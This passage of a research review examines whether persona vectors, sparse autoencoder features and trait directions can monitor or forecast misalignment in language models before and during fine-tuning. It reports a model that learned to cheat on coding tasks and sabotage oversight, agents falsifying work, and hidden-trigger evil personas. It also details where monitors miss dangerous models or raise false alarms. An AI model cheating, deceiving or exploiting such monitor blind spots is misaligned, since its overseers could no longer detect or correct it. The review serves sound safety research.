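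Some of this loss is unavoidable, because correlations tend to fall when the range of cases is narrower. The slopes are more informative. The best-fit line through all eight data points rises by about 12 points of rudeness per unit of reading, but the best-fit line within each kind rises by only 2. An operator who trusted the overall line would expect the answer to the fourth ordinary prompt to be about 36 points ruder than the answer to the first, but the actual difference is 10.

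It can still be useful to detect prompts that ask for a bad character. For example, a company that lets customers write their own system prompts might want to flag the ones that set up an extremist, although software that reads the text might do this equally well. But many sudden shifts happen without any such instruction. To predict those, a monitor has to pick out the few ordinary-looking prompts that will lead to a shift, and a high overall correlation is weak evidence that it can.

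The same issue affects a tool built on this kind of reading. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) let people design an emotional-support chatbot and showed them predictions of its character before they chatted with it. The tool made these predictions by projecting Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the last token of the system prompt onto trait directions. Users misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, but the study treated the projections as the correct answers. The result therefore shows that users and projections disagreed, but not which better predicted how the chatbot would behave.

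Researchers can remove the influence of the prompt by comparing different answers to the same prompt. *AERIC* (2026), a method for detecting harmful dialogue early, learns one of its directions from pairs of safe and unsafe continuations of a single prompt. A monitor that acts before the first word can't use this control, because both continuations start from identical activations at the last prompt token. The fairest test for such a monitor would use different prompts of one kind, such as a few hundred messages from distressed users, only some of which lead to harmful answers.

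Some existing evidence comes close to that. *No Answer Needed* uses one broad kind of prompt, questions with correct answers. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages that differ only in whether the user has taken 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. At the colon before the answer, the reading for "terrified" was clearly higher for the dangerous dose. So readings at the last prompt token can reflect more than the general kind of prompt. WeirdChat is the nearest equivalent for harmful behaviour, and the forecasts there were somewhat informative. None of these tests used persona vectors on prompts of a single kind, so how well they would do is still unknown.

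A monitor that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes how linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, can learn a pattern that accompanies the behaviour in one data set but not elsewhere. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model is playing. A direction found in the default Assistant may therefore work less well once the model has moved away from that persona.

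### Drift over a conversation

In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, models drifted far from the Assistant persona in therapy-like and philosophical discussions but only slightly in coding and writing. Each reading was an average over a whole answer, so it was available only after that answer was finished and could serve as a warning only for later turns.

For each domain, the researchers used five user profiles with 20 topics each, and they gave the models under test no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with three different AI models playing the user, in case one of them led conversations unusually, and found the same pattern each time.

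The average readings in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations fall gradually from turn to turn, but this doesn't show that an operator could see a shift coming, because each conversation may drop suddenly at a different turn. If ten conversations each dropped suddenly by the same amount, one at the first turn, one at the second and so on, their average would fall in a straight line.

Individual turns are more informative. Lu and colleagues used a small separate model to turn each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then fitted a linear formula to about 15,000 messages for each model tested. The latest message predicted the next answer's position on the axis (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous answer (*R*² of 0.10).

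The two results are less at odds than they look. Suppose that an answer's position *p* depends only on the latest user message *m*, plus some noise *e*:

*p*ₜ = *f*(*m*ₜ) + *e*ₜ.

The change from the previous answer is then

*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ = *f*(*m*ₜ) − *f*(*m*ₜ₋₁) + *e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁.

The change in position also depends on the previous message, which the formula did not include. For example, a question about the model's inner life produces a large drop after a coding question but hardly any after another question of the same sort. If successive messages were unrelated and the noise independent, an *R*² of 0.53 to 0.77 for position would imply an *R*² of only about 0.27 to 0.39 for change. Successive messages usually resemble each other, which lowers the figure further. It would fall to 0.10 if the effects of successive messages had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, which is plausible for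 a conversation on one topic. The low figure is therefore about what we would expect if the latest message mostly determined the model's position.

A model can therefore move far from the Assistant in a single turn, with no gradual drift for a monitor to detect. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the user's first message told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the readings were far from the Assistant from the start. They moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, and closer when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After enough practical questions, the readings were back in the Assistant's normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

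*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an equally abrupt change in a model with an evil persona that a hidden trigger in the prompt switches on. Both the readings on an evil direction and the evil content of the answers jumped when the trigger was present and stayed near their normal level otherwise. These readings were also averages over answers, so they don't show whether a reading at the last prompt token, before the answer began, would already have jumped.

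Earlier turns still matter. Lu and colleagues point out that the user's messages depend on what the model has said so far, and in another of their conversations Qwen's readings declined slowly as a user kept insisting that it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin's edit to the stored activations of past answers changed not only what the model called itself but also its answers to 12 questions about topics such as experience and AI morality. The average score for a conscious-AI persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Tracking the readings across turns may therefore help with slow drift, but the next message can still cause a sudden change even when the readings have been steady.

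Some harmless requests also lower the reading, which suggests they would cause false alarms. Lu and colleagues grouped user messages by meaning and found the lowest readings after demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe its experiences, after emotional disclosures, and after requests to write in a particular voice. Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing and practical advice kept the readings high. A request for a rougher, more ironic paragraph is harmless, but it moves the model in the same direction as the conversations that went badly.

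### From a distant persona to a harmful answer

To test whether distance from the Assistant leads to harm, Lu and colleagues ran a separate two-turn experiment. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns, and took a reading over the model's answer to each. They then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful questions, such as a request for ransomware strategies, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

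The reading from the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the second, depending on the model. It gives advance warning, since it was available before the user asked the harmful question. But it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Predictions about a single answer would be less accurate, because each rate is an average over 440 questions, which removes most of the differences between them.

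The prompt-type objection applies here too, since the first turns differ mainly in the role the prompt assigns. Distance from the Assistant separates ordinary professional roles from strange ones, but it cannot rank the strange ones by danger. The model gave harmful answers more often as a demon than as an angel, yet the two are about equally far from the Assistant, so a threshold set to flag the demon would also flag the angel.

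Readings near the Assistant end were more informative, because harmful answers very rarely followed them. The projection is therefore better at identifying conversations that are safe for now than at identifying dangerous ones. But the second turn in this experiment was always a plain harmful question, which these models seldom answer in their default state. If a user instead sends a new persona prompt, it can move the model away from the Assistant within that turn, and the earlier reading would no longer apply.

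## Can a shift be predicted before or during training?

A developer who fine-tunes a model has more time to catch a shift than an operator who has to react to each prompt. The developer can also decide what to do before any user sees the result.

### Screening the training data

Data screening needs only the original model and the examples it is about to learn from. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed scoring each example with a persona vector. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give their score, the projection difference, as

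*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *v* is the persona vector, *x* is a prompt from the training data, *y* is the answer that the data supplies, *y*′ is the answer that the model would have given anyway, and *a* is the activation for a prompt and answer together.

Suppose a training answer has a projection of 6 on a vector for evil. If the model's own answer, *y*′, has a projection of 2, the example scores the difference, 4, and training on it will probably make the model more evil. But if the prompt asks for a villain's speech and the model's own speech also has a projection of 6, the example scores 0, because the model has little to learn from it. The vector filter, a method that takes less compute, leaves out *y*′ and scores both examples 6.

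Influence functions are an older and slower alternative. They estimate how much a behaviour *φ* would change if one training example *z* counted slightly more:

influence of *z* = −∇*φ* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the training loss on the example, which determines how training on it changes the weights. The matrix *H*⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss, and ∇*φ* describes how the behaviour depends on the weights. Usually *φ* is the loss on one test answer, so the method tends to pick out examples worded like that answer. Kowal and colleagues replace this loss with the projection of a test example onto a direction such as a persona vector, and call the result Concept Influence. They show that the projection difference roughly approximates Concept Influence, but ignores the curvature and the way the weights connect one example to another.

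| Method | What earns an example a high score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Its answer lies far along the persona vector | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | Its answer lies further along than the model's own | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | Training on it would make a given test answer more likely | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Training on it would raise the projection of a test example | 1,170 seconds |

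The times for the last two methods leave out the computation of *H*⁻¹, which is expensive in itself.

To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues built four data sets, each half ordinary examples and half misaligned opinions, insecure code, harmful medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics. For each method, they ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked, fine-tuned a model on the rest and had a judge score the model for evil. Concept Influence worked best on all four sets. The two projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the questions used to test for evil. On the mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and the projection difference became less reliable.

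Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples in a data set could make a model much more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples gave a score about ten times higher. A developer who looks only at a data set's average score could therefore miss the most harmful examples.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, which takes the least compute, therefore did best on the most realistic data,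 but there was little evil to remove, and toxic messages are easier to recognise than insecure code.

Data can also cause a shift without containing anything harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to more than 60% as the training answers became more wrong. When the researchers projected the data onto eight persona vectors, the readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism already showed this trend before training.

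They then set a harder test, using 12 recent news events and a false version of each. For one data set, they told a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent story in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so both sets contained only questions and false answers. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but the two had similar projections on every persona vector.

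Filters that read the text did worse than persona vectors. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact data set, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%, although both flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The persona vectors separated the false data from matched true data, but they did not show how much harm the data would do.

A measurement made after training was much more informative. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a probe to recognise statements that a model represents as true, then used it to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still favoured the original fact over the false one. Among the models told to assert the false version, this measure had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment, after excluding one fact that did not fit the pattern. A model that asserts something it still represents as false seems to become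 more misaligned than one that now represents it as true. The training data alone are not enough to predict which of these will happen.

With sparse autoencoder features, researchers can screen for content that no one listed as a trait. Vetter and colleagues ranked their million web documents by 23 features that cause misalignment in steering tests. For 21 of the 23 features, fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents raised the feature's activity, so the ranking predicted the internal change.

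Predicting behaviour was harder. For three of the features, the researchers turned top-ranked documents into questions and answers while keeping the human wording. Training on these gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that run 32% of answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, the rate of misaligned answers reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when the same procedure was applied to random documents. Fewer than 10% of answers in the 10.4% run were incoherent. The feature therefore identified content that raised the risk, but most of the human-written documents it flagged would be false alarms for a developer planning to train on them unchanged.

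Features can also help explain why a method flagged an example. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by the features active in them. With ordinary influence functions, the groups were about legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence produced groups that would be much more useful to a reviewer, about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

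### A feature that rose before behaviour changed

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether their "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o responds to amounts of bad data too small to change behaviour. They fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones, which were either insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. Misaligned answers appeared only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when measured misalignment was still zero.

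This is the best evidence so far that an internal reading can reveal a problem before behavioural tests do. But each point in the comparison is a separate, completed training run, so the result doesn't show how early the feature rises within a run. It shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, which used 44 prompts. A developer could still use the feature, for example to check the data after an early run before collecting more from the same source.

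What counts as a false alarm is less clear. Across the main experiments, the rise in the toxic persona feature separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, and a single test prompt was enough. Yet a threshold low enough to detect training data that is 5% bad would flag models that pass every behavioural test. Some of those alarms might be correct. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than before training, and the model showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

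The researchers later repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning data instead of prompts that bring out misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activity had risen most. Someone reading the descriptions of those 100 features could have noticed these four without knowing what the model would do, but identifying which features cause misalignment still required a behavioural test.

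Watching only for rises in feature activity may also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour. A monitor could track drops in the Assistant's usual features as well as rises in features for a toxic character.

### Reading seven directions at every checkpoint

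*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of monitoring during training. Its monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined them with 30 questions. They subtracted the average activations at the last prompt token to get a direction *d*, which they scaled to length one. They did this once, before fine-tuning. At each checkpoint *k*, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last prompt token and computed

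Δ*s* = (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d*

for each direction, where *h*ₖ is the average at that checkpoint and *h*₀ is the average before training. They then divided by the length of *h*₀, because activations in some models are about 80 times larger than in others. The model never has to write an answer, so a reading costs much less than a behavioural test.

A statistical model then converts the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues fitted one for each language model, using LoRA runs on four data sets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary school mathematics. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers to 72 questions were misaligned. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded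 6%.

The monitor was tested on three new data sets: risky financial advice, subtle professional misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were each trained three times on each set, for a total of 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. Of those checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 safe ones.

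| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Position on the main axis of trait change | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector caught almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven directions but raised 64 false alarms instead of 5. Its threshold accounts for part of this gap. With a random forest instead of a linear formula, the same vector flagged only 8.4% of safe checkpoints but missed 14.7% of dangerous ones. It also ranked checkpoints less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.989 for the seven directions.

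The choice of directions seems to matter more than their number. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The honesty direction alone missed 2.8%. The combination of harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness looked the most robust on the calibration data but missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama.

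The full set of readings helps because ordinary training also moves a model along the main axis, the combination of the seven traits that accounted for 78.6% of the variation across the calibration runs. Movement along this axis mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far. Two Llama runs ended up equally far along the axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%, so distance did not reliably indicate how misaligned a model had become.

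To check that the monitor was not just detecting fine-tuning in general, Nghiem and colleagues used a data set of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a matching story that took safety seriously. They then trained each model separately on 1,000 reckless stories and 1,000 careful ones. Models trained on the reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with no more than 0.5% for those trained on the careful stories.

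In Llama, the careful stories moved the readings 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. Across all 312 checkpoints in this test, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The six it missed had true misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%. Four were in Qwen, where the monitor missed half of the dangerous checkpoints.

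The false-positive rate in the main test was low partly because many of the safe checkpoints were easy to classify. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from the 12 runs on number sequences, which all stayed safe and moved the readings very little. The monitor flagged none of these. The other 95 came from runs that later became dangerous, and the monitor flagged 5 of these checkpoints (5.3%), which could equally count as early warnings. Nearly half of all the checkpoints in the test were dangerous, a far higher share than a developer would normally face.

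The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed 6% in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. Only Llama's runs on financial advice had a consistent lead, which averaged 10 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

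This result doesn't settle whether earlier warning is possible. The researchers fitted the monitor to predict the rate of misalignment at the current checkpoint, so a well-fitted monitor should raise an alarm when that rate crosses the line. A monitor fitted to the rate 20 or 50 steps later might do better. The moment of crossing is also uncertain. If all 72 answers are scorable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers is below the line and one more puts it above, so a single unusual answer can shift the crossing by a checkpoint or more.

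### How the monitor fails in new settings

The error rates apply to the kind of training the researchers used to calibrate the monitor. They also tested the monitor on several variations of that training without adjusting the threshold.

| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New data, same models and method | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Same, with reworded trait prompts | 8.8% | 2.0% |
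| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4, an unseen model with 14 billion parameters | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, also unseen | 100% | 0.0% |
| Models already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0.0% |

For full fine-tuning, a second type of statistical model gave a similar result, missing 21.5%. The readings ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the predicted rates were too low. Nghiem and colleagues cut the misses to 8.9% by using the true labels to choose a better threshold afterwards. To get those labels, a developer would have to run the behavioural tests that the monitor is meant to replace.

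The failure on Qwen 14B was also partly due to scale. Refitting the monitor with calibration runs from that model cut the share it missed from 100% to 16.4%. An operator could not have predicted from the readings alone that the monitor would work on Phi-4 and fail on Qwen.

Recalibration did not make the monitor reliable on models that were already misaligned. Depending on the threshold for counting a checkpoint as dangerous, it either flagged almost everything or missed a large share of the dangerous checkpoints. One of the better compromises was a threshold of 22% misaligned answers, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. Much of the problem is probably that the monitor measures change since the start of training, so a bad character already present in the starting model is part of the baseline. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model of unknown history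 would therefore need a different check on the starting model.

Calibration also requires enough examples of dangerous training. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor without the three sets of harmful advice but with the extreme-sports stories, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints on the advice data. When they removed the stories too, it missed 68%. The calibration data for three of the four models then contained only zero to three dangerous checkpoints. So a developer has to produce misaligned models deliberately before the monitor can detect an accidental one, and it may still miss a kind of misalignment that none of those models showed.

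Long training causes the opposite problem, false alarms. When models were trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions, a simpler alarm that used only distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints, although the models stayed safe. Adding the number of training steps to this alarm cut false alarms to zero in three models and 2.8% in the fourth, and it still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice. But one version of the alarm that combined the step count with all seven readings flagged 95% of Llama's safe checkpoints.

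### A forecast from the first update

Nadaf tried to forecast the effect of fine-tuning before it had changed the model at all. For each test prompt, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length and computed a margin,

*M* = log *p*(misaligned answer) − log *p*(aligned answer),

which rises as the misaligned answer becomes relatively more likely. The optimizer, a standard one called Adam, begins by moving every trainable weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The direction of this first step is *u* = −sign(∇*L*), and the forecast is

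*R* = ∇*M* · *u*,

the rate at which the margin would start to change if the weights moved along *u*.

Nadaf compared the forecasts for 75 groups of test prompts with the actual changes in the margin during training on insecure code and on its educational counterpart. The correlation was 0.77 to 0.80, and the forecasts were as good for step 375 as for step 20.

However, this correlation is between prompts within a training run, so it shows only that the first step predicts which margins will move most. A developer wants to know which data set is dangerous. Suppose one data set raises three margins by 1, 2 and 3, and another raises them by 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. A forecast of 1, 2 and 3 for both correlates perfectly with the results within each run but doesn't help anyone choose between the data sets.

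Nadaf's results are close to this. The forecasts for the insecure and educational sets had a correlation of 0.99, and the average difference between them was only about 7% of the effect they shared. As expected, the forecast was higher for insecure code in 69% of the prompt groups. But ordinary chat data pushed the margin towards misalignment more strongly than insecure code, and insecure code with the link between requests and answers destroyed pushed it more strongly still. A developer who ranked data sets by this forecast would have rejected the harmless chat before the intact insecure code.

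The models' behaviour did not confirm the ranking either, since those trained on insecure code misbehaved no more often than those trained on the educational set. The forecast also relies on the probabilities of answers that Nadaf chose in advance rather than on a persona direction, so its success or failure gives little evidence about whether a persona reading could predict a shift.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning can move a model in opposite directions

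A monitor that reads a persona direction during training relies on misaligned models moving towards the persona. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, show that this movement can depend on the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure-code data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Over four repetitions, the LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned models, which was no clear increase over training on secure code.

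They built a persona direction by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers, then measured its cosine similarity with the change in the model's activations. The similarity was +0.11 for LoRA, which had moved the model towards the misaligned persona, and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, which had moved it away. Among LoRA runs, the similarity fell from +0.17 with rank 1 to +0.05 with rank 64, where the rank is the number of columns in the matrix *B*.

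Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it relies on a bad character the model can already play, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without that character. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, which fits this explanation, although these are single runs at one learning rate. Smaller Qwen models did not show the same pattern.

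Whether training appears to move the model towards or away from the persona depends on the test text. The first measurements used the same answers from which the researchers had built the direction. The researchers then repeated the measurements on 200 answers that the original model had written to 20 unrelated questions. On these answers, LoRA also moved the model away from the persona, with similarities of −0.03 to −0.08, and full fine-tuning moved it further away, at −0.21. The order of the two methods stayed the same, but an alarm triggered by any movement towards the persona would have missed the LoRA run. Comparing the run with a control would have worked better, because training on insecure code still gave a higher reading than training on secure code.

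The result also depends on which direction is measured. Training on insecure code changed the LoRA models' weights 3.7 times as much along Drake and Eberstadt's direction as would be expected by chance. With a persona vector built using the method of Chen and colleagues, the figure was at most 1.5 for every kind of training. In another repetition, the LoRA model almost never gave misaligned answers, yet its activations had moved further towards the persona than those of the secure-code control. This could be an early sign of a shift or a false alarm.

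Full fine-tuning is not generally safe. On bad medical advice, it made the same model misaligned in about 22% of answers. Nghiem and colleagues trained their smaller models on risky financial advice and subtle professional misinformation. LoRA and full fine-tuning both produced misalignment and moved the models in nearly the same direction, with similarities of at least 0.91. The opposite movement that Drake and Eberstadt found may therefore be limited to cases where only one method produces the bad character. In their case, the persona reading tracked behaviour correctly, but only when compared with a control.

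### How abrupt the change is

Under LoRA, the change looks gradual. In the runs of Nghiem and colleagues, movement along the main axis built up over about 60 steps, so a monitor that took a reading every 10 steps would get about six readings during the change. Under full fine-tuning, the movement had already levelled off by the first reading at step 10, so the data don't show how quickly it happened within those steps. Many of the models were already misbehaving by then. Across the full fine-tuning runs, 382 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous, compared with 217 of 468 under LoRA.

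Other experiments also suggest an early change. In Nadaf's LoRA runs, the first step predicted part of the change in margins, and that part was essentially complete by step 20, the earliest checkpoint, and hardly grew by step 375. In the 626-step runs on financial advice, Nghiem and colleagues' alarm first went off between steps 20 and 100, depending on the model. The change may be slower in reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, misalignment increased as training went on, although later checkpoints also became less coherent.

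A gradual rise in the readings gives useful warning only if it starts before the behaviour changes, and in most of the 24 dangerous runs the readings and the behaviour crossed the threshold together. Taking readings more often would mainly shorten the delay between the start of a shift and its detection. For LoRA runs like these, a reading every 10 steps is enough to follow the change, but a developer who wanted to stop training within a few steps of the crossing would need more frequent readings.

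Full fine-tuning at the settings that Nghiem and colleagues used would require readings every step or two from the start. This is practical for about the first 20 steps, since each reading only involves running the model on 115 short prompts. The right interval also depends on the learning rate and the number of examples per step, because both affect how far the model moves between readings. A sensible schedule would start with very frequent readings and space them out only once they stop changing.

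## When does the reading mislead?

A developer who takes frequent readings over many training runs will soon have thousands of checkpoints, nearly all of them safe. Published error rates come from a very different mix. In the test by Nghiem and colleagues, nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous, and that the monitors make errors at the same rates as in that test. The monitor using seven trait directions would miss 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flag 2.0% of the safe ones. The monitor using the single persona vector would miss 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and flag 25.5% of the safe ones.

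| | Seven trait directions | One persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 98 | 96 |
| False alarms | 198 | 2,525 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 33% | 4% |
| The same share in the original test | 98% | 77% |

If *p* is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

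For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate *f* has to be about 1% if 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, and about 0.01% if one in 10,000 is.

The 1% is an assumption, and the error rates are uncertain too. Given the 95% confidence intervals of Nghiem and colleagues, there could be anywhere from 40 to 436 false alarms with the seven directions and from 1,168 to 4,158 with the persona vector. The figure of 198 may be too high, because most runs in practice would stay safe and none of the test's false alarms came from safe runs. But the test included only 12 safe runs. Even if those were typical, zero alarms among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22%.

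The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only triggers a behavioural test, the seven directions reduce 10,000 tests to about 300, and even the persona vector eliminates almost three quarters of the 10,000. But a monitor is probably unusable if 96% of its alarms are false and each one interrupts a user's conversation.

The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the probe may then miss many more real cases. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, tested a probe that detected falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records containing falsified work. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, a third as many. Even a 1% rate adds up over a long task. If turns were independent, the probe would flag about 18% of honest 20-turn tasks. The agents were Gemini models, but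 the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their records. A probe on the agent's own activations might do better.

### Innocent reasons for a high reading

Wang and colleagues found that the pretraining passages that most strongly activate GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature are quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the feature responded most to those meant to change the assistant's persona, which an operator would want to detect. But novelists, history teachers and people arguing against extremists also need such quotations, so the feature could activate on their legitimate requests too.

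When a user asks for a villain's monologue and the model writes one, a high reading is accurate because the model is playing a villain, but it doesn't show that the model has become dangerous. The reading itself can be misleading when the model quotes a fascist speech to rebut it and remains the Assistant throughout. Suppose the quotation takes up 100 of the answer's 400 tokens and has an average projection of 10, while the rest averages 2. The whole answer then averages 4, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would raise an alarm even though the average for the model's own words is below the threshold.

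No published study appears to report how often persona vectors flag fiction, history lessons, quoted extremism or requested role-play. The closest measurements are of deception probes. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind misalignment research, tested existing probes on honest text that shared some surface features with deception. The probes often had high false-positive rates, and harmless sarcasm and recital frequently triggered them. Persona vectors could easily make similar mistakes, but these results don't measure how often they do.

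*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a related problem with probes for harmful requests. It uses 450 pairs of requests about the same material, one harmful and one legitimate, such as a security researcher's request to analyse harmful instructions. A probe can score the harmful request higher within a pair and still fail as a filter, because much of the score depends on the subject, as with persona readings that mostly separate kinds of prompt. Suppose the legitimate and harmful requests score 2 and 3 in one pair and 6 and 7 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the legitimate one that scored 6. An operator sees single requests, without the matching request that would show how much of the score comes from the subject.

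The user's language can also change the reading. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports vectors that contrast the Assistant with five roles at the far end of the Assistant Axis. The average projection was 47.0 for languages with plentiful training text, 37.0 for a middle group and 20.3 for languages with little. A monitor that raises an alarm when the model seems to leave the Assistant persona would therefore need a different threshold for each group.

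However, some of those alarms might be informative. The vector's length, the distance between the average Assistant activation and the average for the other roles, fell from 17.5 in the first group to 8.9 in the last. If the Assistant is less distinct from other characters in these languages, the model's default character may really be weaker there. Only a comparison of the model's behaviour across languages could settle that.

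### Directions that change with the character

Monitors may work worst after a shift has begun, because the direction for a trait changes with the persona the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that differences between a trait's directions under different personas matched differences in how well probes and steering worked.

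The geometry shows why a probe would weaken. Let *d* be the direction for a trait in the default Assistant and *d*′ the direction for the same trait in another persona, both of length one. If the trait increases by an amount *t* along *d*′, the reading along *d* changes by

*t* (*d* · *d*′),

which is *t* times the cosine similarity of the two directions. With a similarity of 0.6, an increase of 10 changes the reading by only 6, which might not be enough to cross the threshold. The same loss can occur between languages. The vectors for languages with little training text had an average similarity of 0.71 with the English one, so a monitor built in English would register about 71% of a change in the Assistant persona there.

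A direction can also stay the same while what it measures changes. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that measures how much a model likes a task. In the default Assistant, the reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil persona, the reading for the phishing email becomes high. The direction still measures preferences, but they are those of whichever character the model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same for a direction that encodes whether a claim is true.

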